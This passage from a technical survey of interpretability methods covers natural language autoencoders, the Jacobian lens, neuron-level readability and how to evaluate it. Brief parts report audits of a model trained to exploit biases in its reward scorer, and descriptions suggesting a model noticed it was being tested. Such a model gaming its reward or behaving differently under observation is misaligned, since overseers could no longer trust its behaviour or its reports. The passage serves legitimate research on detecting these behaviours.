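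Editing a description provides a more direct test. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the line break suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from the original description $z$ and another from the edited one $z'$, and added the difference to the model's real activation:

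$$h\;\to\;h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},\qquad \Delta=R(z')-R(z),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. This worked about half the time, with endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Sometimes the line became incoherent.

Adding a direction for "mouse" might make the word "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that didn't mention any answer. The model had to name a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce the setup through the public version of the model.

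Anthropic also tested NLAs on a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. Automated auditors with an NLA discovered this motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

### Invented details

The most serious fault of NLAs is that their descriptions can include made-up details. The description of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a source that was not in the passage.

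Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract the claims from descriptions and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other specifics. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading descriptions for themes and repeated points, and confirming anything important by another method. Active SAE features generally agreed with the descriptions, but these features are often too broad to confirm a specific claim.

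With more training, the rate of false claims stayed about the same and the quality of the writing fell steadily. Removing a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. False claims related to the passage also helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that we should expect this from a score that rewards a description for how closely the activation can be reconstructed from it, not for being true. Its example is a description with two parts, that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model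 is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

Readers can check a description's claims about the passage by reading the passage, but they have no such direct check for claims about the model's reasoning. In one safety test, descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 regarded the scenario as artificial, although its answer never mentioned this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined such claims indirectly. Descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and usually less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. Adding a direction associated with being tested to the activations also made these mentions more frequent, and subtracting it made them less frequent.

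These results are good evidence that the descriptions reflect something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this difference need not be a belief about being tested, because a representation of artificial wording or benchmark formatting could change in the same way. The distinction matters to an auditor who wants to know why a model behaved well.

### Tests with known answers

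Later researchers looked for cases where they could establish independently what a description should contain. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small public model, and asked Qwen to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read the NLA's descriptions of a few tokens than when it read the document. They take this to mean that the descriptions reveal knowledge the model has but doesn't report. Training may instead have made the verbalizer better than the original Qwen at interpreting clues in the text. The documents did contain such clues, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the documents alone.

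Researchers get clearer evidence by training a model to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. They then check whether an NLA reveals the word, which it can't copy from the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve such models using NLAs trained only on the original versions, and the descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead had the verbalizer describe the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's, which revealed the word for most models. Bazzani and Mossing found the word most often at the token that opens the model's reply, before the reply contains any hints, though a verbalizer might sometimes guess the word from the hints.

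Results were worse in tests of how a model reached an answer. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, tested public NLAs on mathematics problems that models had to answer without writing out steps. They concluded that the descriptions might reveal the hidden reasoning, but "definitely not reliably".

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. To check whether it had, they also ran each question without the hint. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes to the method clearly helped. A single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether an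 edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

Longer training made some descriptions less useful. Scores for identifying a book's period and for naming a plausible method for a mathematics problem rose early in training and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. This is direct evidence that variance explained does not reliably indicate how informative a description is.

When Bazzani and Mossing used a reward that penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer errors because they became vague. For an announcement about a Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with this reward mentioned a "likely university setting". Using the reward for only 50 steps at the end of training worked better, making claims about the text substantially more accurate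 with little extra vagueness. The judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so this doesn't show that claims about the model's reasoning became more accurate.

### The Jacobian lens

NLAs take a lot of compute to run because they write about 500 tokens for each activation. The Jacobian lens is a simpler alternative that needs much less compute and describes an activation with a ranked list of single words or pieces of words. It appeared in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026).

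A language model's last layer already has a direction for every token in its vocabulary, and the activation's score along each direction determines how likely the model is to produce that token next. These directions may not suit an earlier layer, because the layers in between transform the activation. The Jacobian lens estimates the average effect of that transformation:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

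The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at position $t'$, which is either the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 passages. It is meant to capture what an activation generally disposes the model to say, and not just its effect in one passage. The lens then computes

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

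where $W_U$ contains the directions for the vocabulary, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

Suppose the final-layer directions for "rabbit" and "carrot" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an earlier activation is (1, 2). Comparing the activation directly with these directions would rank "carrot" first. But if the later layers swap the two numbers, $J_\ell h_\ell$ is (2, 1), and the lens ranks "rabbit" first. The same calculation can be useful for any direction at the layer, including the output of a single neuron.

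When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting, the lens returned words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues discuss an experiment that tested whether such words affect the model's output in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Replacing the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage made it say that the passage was in French, but it continued to write in Spanish. The direction therefore affected what the model reported about the language but not which language it used.

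Because the lens is a fixed formula, it can't make up details as a verbalizer can. It also can't show how the words it returns are related. If it returns "fake" for a page of search results, a reader still has to work out whether the model represents the results, the website or the whole scenario as fake. The lens misses most of what an activation contains, because many concepts have no single-token name and the lens directions account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer.

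The lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, based on the finding that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average. It groups similar activations, calculates a separate average for each group, and learns a weight for each one, mostly to discard the groups that produce poor results. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

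## Reading the model's own neurons

A sparse autoencoder or a verbalizer is a separate system trained to represent a network, so it can be wrong about that network. Supporters of the fifth approach avoid this source of error by describing the neurons themselves, which the network already uses to compute. In the formula $A\approx UV$, each neuron becomes its own concept, so $U$ equals $A$ and the reconstruction error is zero.

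That doesn't establish whether people can read the result. For several years most researchers thought people couldn't, and in autumn 2026 the question became a public dispute.

### What one neuron computes

The dispute is mostly about MLP neurons, which make up the wide inner layers of a language model. For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. A neuron reads this list, $x$, computes one number from it, and adds a fixed vector $w$, multiplied by that number, back to the list. In many recent models the number is

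$$n(x)=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $g$ and $u$ are trained weights. The first factor works as a gate. If $g\cdot x$ is −5, it is about −0.03, and the neuron adds almost nothing. If $g\cdot x$ is 3, it is about 2.86, so the neuron adds $5.7w$ when $u\cdot x$ is 2 and subtracts $5.7w$ when $u\cdot x$ is −2. One neuron can therefore play different roles when it is positive and when it is negative. Researchers call the two signs its poles and often describe them separately.

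Neurons are also special among the possible directions. Rotating a set of concepts can make them unreadable without losing any information, so the information alone doesn't determine which set to use. But a network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the inputs first and rotating back afterwards can change the result. For example, if two neurons with a ReLU receive 1 and −1, the ReLU returns (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). This difference can lead training to line concepts up with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that.

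### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 and scored the descriptions by simulation. Nick Cammarata started the project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. He recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In another 2023 study, by Bricken and colleagues, the rater couldn't form any interpretation of the median neuron.

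A low simulation score can mean that a neuron has no single meaning, that the description was poor, or that the simulating model used a good description badly. The early studies couldn't easily separate these causes, and many researchers moved to sparse autoencoders. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes polysemantic neurons as widespread and argues that methods which describe a neuron in a single pass struggle with them.

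### As few neurons as features

A practical argument for SAEs was that a behaviour seemed to involve far fewer SAE features than neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with sentence openings such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", not "is". They looked for the smallest set of neurons that would let Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb.

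They gave each neuron a score by comparing the sentence with its counterpart, "The parent":

$$\text{score}=\Delta v\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}.$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences, and $m$ is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the others to their average activations, and calculated how much of the model's preference survived:

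$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $C$ is the model with only the chosen neurons intact, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron averaged. If the whole model prefers "are" by 4 points, the averaged model by 0 and the chosen neurons by 3.8, the result is 0.95. In the reverse test, the researchers averaged only the chosen neurons, which should destroy the preference.

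About 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests, roughly matching SAE features. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs. Researchers had measured the layer's output, after the network had added up all the neurons' vectors, which takes about 100 times as many units as measuring the neurons directly. They had also calculated $\partial m/\partial v$ with a method that is noisy in deep networks. A newer method, which replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same result for the sentence in question, closed the remaining gap.

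The comparison somewhat favoured the SAEs, because the researchers included the SAEs' reconstruction error as an extra unit, which nobody can interpret. However, choosing between "is" and "are" is a simple task, and all the sentences followed a few templates. Even a short list of neurons may also be hard to interpret. The second case partly addresses this concern. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, the researchers found small groups of neurons for separate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the answer by adjusting them.

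### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata made a much broader claim in an essay published in October 2026. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had a single main job, though many also had a few smaller, related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata's team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

The essay also offers a new explanation for neurons with mixed responses, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". Later in training it also detected "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which means the same thing but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would probably call it polysemantic, because "iy" and "do it yourself" have no obvious connection.

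If concepts branch out from one another, a neuron's concepts should be related. Under superposition, a network puts concepts together just because they don't interfere, so knowing one of a neuron's concepts would tell us almost nothing about the rest. But relationships are easy to find in hindsight. For example, someone could link "do it yourself" to flat-pack furniture, furniture to Sweden, and Sweden to the Nobel Prize. The branching explanation is strongest where researchers have watched a neuron acquire each branch during training, as Cammarata reports doing.

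Even then, the branches make a neuron harder to read, because someone who learns that the "iy" neuron is active still has to find out which of the three things the model detected.

Some of the essay's evidence comes from image classifiers. The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1 and responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features and the same size and data. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, whereas the superposition hypothesis would suggest that they mix unrelated things. If other researchers reach the same judgements about these neurons, this is good evidence that the architecture caused much of the difficulty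 in interpreting the original ones.

### Predicting when a neuron fires

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports measurements on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few small groups of neurons called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every pass through the model, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. An analyst can therefore learn a lot from a neuron's strong activations and mostly ignore the weak ones, where earlier researchers had found much of the confusion.

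To find out what each neuron does, the team traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations into "modes" that involve similar connections. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

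- **Detection.** A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for the real activations undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
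- **Writing new text.** Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the test easy. Few random passages have anything to do with Colorado, so a vague description such as "western American states" might do almost as well as the right one. Passages about Utah would make the test harder. When a neuron rarely fires, a judge who is usually right can still flag most passages by mistake. Suppose the judge is 95% accurate both for passages that activate the neuron and for those that don't, and the neuron fires in one passage out of 100. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

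The simulation result is more informative because it depends on what the neuron does in the network. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10, and 0.08 of that increase could be undone, a score of 73% would mean the predictions undid 73% of that 0.08, or about 0.058. But the test covers only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest makes outside tests more valuable, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

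### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, ran one such test in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron contributes, using the Jacobian lens to turn its output vector into words. Most earlier researchers had judged neurons by the text that activates them.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model's output toward "John". The tool is John the Ripper, and tradition attributes the Gospel to John. An automatic description of the neuron, based on when it activates, didn't mention the name.

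In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure counts single occasions on which a neuron adds two unrelated things, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning across all text. The "John" neuron counts in favour of neurons by this measure, although a reader can't tell from its activity alone whether the subject is passwords or the Bible. An output description helps explain what the model is about to say, but is less helpful for explaining why.

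In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons, which need no training or labels, to detect harmful text and to change a model's behaviour. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed the model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods did.

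### What counts as one meaning

The shares of neurons found readable in 2023 (1.7%) and 2026 (90%) aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models and different criteria. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria that researchers use: a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, fits a short description, plays a single causal role, or can't be split further. A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, the "John" neuron seems to play a single role but doesn't respond to a coherent set of inputs. Bills and colleagues tested whether a short description predicted a neuron's activations, which is a stricter test than whether the neuron has one main role.

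Cammarata agrees that the 90% depends on where researchers set the threshold for weak activations and on what they count as one thing. One neuron activates strongly on the *Titanic* and more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Whether those are one thing or three is partly a matter of taste. Cammarata doesn't think much depends on the exact number, and cares more about why a neuron's concepts belong together. But the number matters to people who read the explanations, because it determines how often a short label will mislead them.

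The results may also depend on the text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what text Goodfire used and suggests harder material, including gibberish, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to defeat its safety training. This matters because people often want an explanation when a model behaves unusually, and loss can rise sharply on rare text even when the average rise is small. Goodfire's experiment with newly written text partly answers this objection by showing that descriptions can work outside the original collection, but it doesn't show that they list everything that activates a neuron.

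### How many neurons an explanation needs

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they had to keep still rose.

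| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's figure also leaves out one expert that is always active. When inneratom-ai included that expert, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12%.

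The router may account for some of the apparent order too. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in law whatever they compute. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when ordinary clustering sorted the tokens as when the router did. The group hasn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

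A list of 286,000 neurons is too long for anyone to read, even if every label is perfect. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 because they asked a narrower question. Comparing "The parents" with "The parent" cancels out everything the two sentences share, whereas the loss reflects everything that helps the model predict the next token. Neurons can therefore give a short explanation of why a model chose one answer over another, but a complete account of even a single prediction would have to be condensed, which again risks leaving out something important.

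### Objections from other researchers

Several well-known researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, gives three of their responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field, and estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

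Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The companion paper came out three weeks later and partly answers Potts's complaint, since it contains measurements that others can check. Hilton's point is harder to answer, because labelling each neuron doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce an output together. It is difficult to see, though, how anyone could measure 0.01% of a model's workings.

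AlexNet, an older image classifier, also provides direct evidence against neurons. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared its most important neurons with its most important principal components, the directions that PCA finds. The components accounted for more of what the network does, and people in a user study found them significantly easier to interpret. PCA did badly with people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment compared it with NMF and clustering, not with neurons. The result is also compatible with Bau and colleagues' finding that neurons matched more concepts than randomly rotated directions, because principal components follow the main patterns in the activations and so aren't random.

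Supporters of reading neurons can reply that AlexNet is an old design, and that Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 shows how much architecture matters. Dey and colleagues limit their advice to networks like AlexNet. A similar comparison on a current language model, with human judges, would test this reply better.

Both sides could also be right about different parts of a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects networks to pack overlapping concepts into the residual stream but not into MLP neurons. The residual stream needs more compression because it has to carry information for many later layers, and overlap everywhere would produce too much interference. If this is correct, people could read MLP neurons one at a time but would still need another method for the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries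 for Claude 3 Sonnet.

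## Whether readability scores predict understanding and usefulness

Every approach has evidence that its concepts are readable, but the evidence comes from different tests. People picked the odd one out among ACE's image segments 99% of the time and matched image regions to HU-MCD's concepts 70% of the time. A language model that read Goodfire's neuron descriptions judged 95% of passages correctly, but because the tests differ, this doesn't mean that neurons are more readable than HU-MCD's concepts.

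Guessing explains part of the difference. If a test has $n$ options and people are right a share $p$ of the time, their score above chance is

$$\frac{p-1/n}{1-1/n}.$$

This gives 0.63 for HU-MCD, with five options. It gives 0.90 for the neurons if half the passages were random text. But the formula doesn't account for how plausible the wrong answers were. HU-MCD's participants had to reject other concepts from the same class, while the language model only had to reject text that was usually unrelated to the neuron.

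A high score can also mislead. People may pass the test without knowing what the concept responds to, or they may know what it responds to and still be unable to predict the model's behavior or improve the model.

### Better fit, worse topics

Researchers ran into this problem years earlier with topic models, which find themes in a collection of documents. A topic model represents each topic as a list of word probabilities and each document as a mixture of topics, much as a dictionary represents an activation as a sum of concepts. Researchers usually judged these models by held-out likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the words in documents it wasn't trained on.

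Chang and colleagues invented the intruder test to check whether the topics also made sense to people. They fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. Each question mixed a topic's five most probable words with one word from elsewhere, and eight people tried to pick out the added word. For one topic, the five words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people chose "taxis" instead of the added word.

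The correlated topic model, which learns which topics tend to occur together, usually predicted unseen documents best, but its topics scored worst on the intruder test. Across all the models, better prediction tended to go with slightly worse scores on that test. The correlated model also generally did worst when people saw the beginning of a document with four topics and had to pick the topic that didn't belong.

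The test itself may explain some of this. Chang and colleagues suggest that the outsider sometimes came from a topic closely related to the one shown, which would make it harder to spot. The correlated model may therefore have had harder questions as well as worse topics.

The result still matters for dictionaries of concepts because reconstruction error resembles held-out likelihood. Both measure how well a model captures the data, and neither measures whether people can recognise the parts. Two dictionaries can have the same reconstruction error but differ greatly in readability, as rotating a set of concepts shows. The topic model results suggest that in practice a better fit can even go with worse readability.

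In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) looked for the same mismatch in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They tested every combination of three SAE designs, three image networks and three image datasets. All 27 reconstructed the activations well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance, but their average simulation scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The combination with the worst reconstruction had the second-best simulation score, 0.42, while another that explained 98.9% of the variance scored only 0.15.

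The simulation score also did not agree with a separate measure based on how similar a feature's images are. Researchers can't use reconstruction error to choose the more readable of two dictionaries, but they still need it to be low, because a dictionary that loses information can't support a complete explanation.

### Bigger networks are no easier to read

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether readability improves by itself as networks get better. It might, because a larger network has more room to give each concept its own neuron, and a more accurate one might rely on things people would also notice. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 units from nine image networks.

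For each unit, people saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two further images would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time. On average, they were right about 80% of the time. This varied very little between networks, even though the networks ranged from 6.8 to 89 million parameters and their training sets from about 1 million to 400 million images. People were right less often for two newer designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, than for GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study.

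The 80% came from the easiest version of the test, in which one image was among those in ImageNet that activated the unit most and the other was among those that activated it least. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and accuracy fell sharply. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that people found easiest in the first test did not necessarily stay easy with less extreme images.

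This would be unfair if the weaker images formed a separate group with a different meaning, but the activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign of such a group. People had apparently learned what the strongest images had in common, but not much about the unit's ordinary behaviour.

The image study tested single neurons, and SAE features might be easier to interpret at weaker activations. Paulo and Belrose took the intruder test themselves on 56 features from a small language model. They were right 78% of the time on the strongest examples and 65% across all strengths, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy fell less than in the image study, but their task was also easier. All four genuine examples in a question had similar strengths, so someone judging weak activations could compare them with other weak activations. In the image study, people had to generalise from the strongest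 examples to weaker ones, as a reader does when using a label based on a feature's top examples.

Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful relation between how rarely a unit is active and how easy it is to read. This suggests that sparsity is a poor stand-in for readability, though the result may not extend to SAE features, which are usually much sparser than the neurons in these networks.

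### Predicting the model on new inputs

Knowing what a unit responds to is not enough to predict what the model will do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) directly measured how well people could make such predictions, in a forward simulation with 1,150 participants. The study tested six kinds of heatmap rather than concepts, but the CRAFT researchers later used its design.

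In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and, in most groups, explanations. They then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without explanations. Hiding the explanations during the test matters because they can give away the answer. That probably inflated ECO-Concept's scores. On the tasks with huskies and foxes, the network was wrong half the time, so participants couldn't succeed by just naming the animal.

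Heatmaps helped on the husky and leaf tasks but not on the fox task. Which heatmaps helped most also varied by task. Plain saliency maps were among the least useful for huskies but tied for the most useful for leaves. A control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture, independently of the network. Their accuracy was between 0.94 and 1.02 times that of people with no explanation, so the gains didn't come merely from having something extra to look at.

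Colin and colleagues then asked what might predict these gains. They were not predicted by a standard faithfulness score, which measures how far the network's score falls when the most important pixels are removed. Heatmaps that did well on it were sometimes among the least useful. A better predictor was how much the highlighted parts of the two classes resembled each other. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people learn to look at the ears but not how to tell them apart.

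Although this suggests that concepts should succeed where heatmaps fail, CRAFT's concepts didn't help people with the foxes either, perhaps because they weren't fine enough to separate two such similar animals. They had helped people a lot with the huskies. A score for how recognisable the concepts are wouldn't reveal this difference, because it doesn't account for what people already know about the task or how simple the network's rule is.

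### Do model judges agree with people?

Experiments with people are too slow to run on every feature of a large dictionary, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, checked whether such scores stay the same when someone repeats the measurement and whether they measure what they are meant to, two criteria borrowed from psychological testing.

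Three people rated 100 neurons and 100 SAE features from Pythia-70M, a small language model. They rated each from 1 to 5 twice, once for the words that activate it and once for the words it makes the model more likely to produce. The raters agreed well with one another.

The simulation score was less consistent. Scores from two runs on the same concepts correlated below 0.9, the usual minimum for an acceptable test. The score correlated fairly well with people's ratings of the activating words (0.70), but hardly at all with their ratings of the output words (0.12). It also cost about a dollar per concept.

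Li and colleagues proposed a much cheaper score. It takes the words most associated with a concept, represents each word as a list of numbers, and averages the similarity of every pair. For two words with the lists $q$ and $r$, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,r)=\frac{q\cdot r}{\|q\|\,\|r\|}.$$

A feature with the words "north", "west", "east" and "South" scores high, while one with "task", "carbohydrates", "radiation" and "musician" scores low. When calculated from the activating words, this score ranked concepts similarly to people (a rank correlation of 0.70) and did no worse than simulation (0.67). A version calculated from the output words reached 0.80.

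It is a little worrying that such a simple measure does so well, since it contains no description of the concept and makes no predictions. Either similar words are most of what makes a concept readable, or people who rate concepts from short lists of words are mostly judging how similar the words look. The human ratings also bunched between 2 and 4, and they showed a smaller gap between neurons and SAE features than the automatic scores did. An automatic score can therefore rank methods correctly and still exaggerate the difference between them.

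We shouldn't expect perfect agreement, because random error in either measurement lowers the correlation between them. In classical test theory,

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y},$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. If both are 0.8, even a perfect judge would show a correlation of only 0.8 with people.

Later studies have mostly reported good agreement. Paulo and Belrose compared their own answers on the intruder test with Claude Sonnet 3.5's. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) had three people predict activations from descriptions and compared their predictions with GPT-5-mini's. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), three graduate students matched each description to one of three sets of text. *From Input to Output* (2026) had two researchers rate how plausible its interpretations were.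 Chiaburu and colleagues asked 16 people to predict how strongly parts of pictures would activate two features.

| Study | Number of features | What people did | Agreement with the model or automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 56 | Found the outsider | Rank correlation 0.85 |
| *C$^{2}$R* | 30 | Predicted activations from a description | 97.3% of answers matched; scores correlated at 0.74 |
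| *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* | 100 | Matched a description to a set of text | Model passed a statistical test for replacing an annotator |
| *From Input to Output* | 40 | Rated plausibility | Same pass or fail for 37 and 38 of 40 features |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | 2 | Predicted activations in pictures | Correlation 0.62 across 14 pictures |

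The strongest support comes from the 56 features, because the people and the model did the same task and neither relied on a written description. Claude also tended to rate features as less readable than the people did, so it probably wasn't passing them because of patterns too obscure for people to notice. But the people were the two researchers, who know far better than most readers what a feature tends to look like.

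In *C$^{2}$R*, how closely the model appears to match people depends on the statistic. They gave the same answer 97.3% of the time, but their scores shared only about 55% of their variance ($0.74^2$). We would expect this gap if most of the questions were easy. Almost any judge can tell that a recipe won't activate a feature for court cases, so the harder questions determine which features score well.

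The evidence from pictures is the weakest. A correlation across pictures for two features can't show whether the judge would rank hundreds of features as people would, and the uncertainty range is wide (0.13 to 0.87). The judge also saw captions instead of the pictures, so a low score may mean the caption left out the relevant texture or shape.

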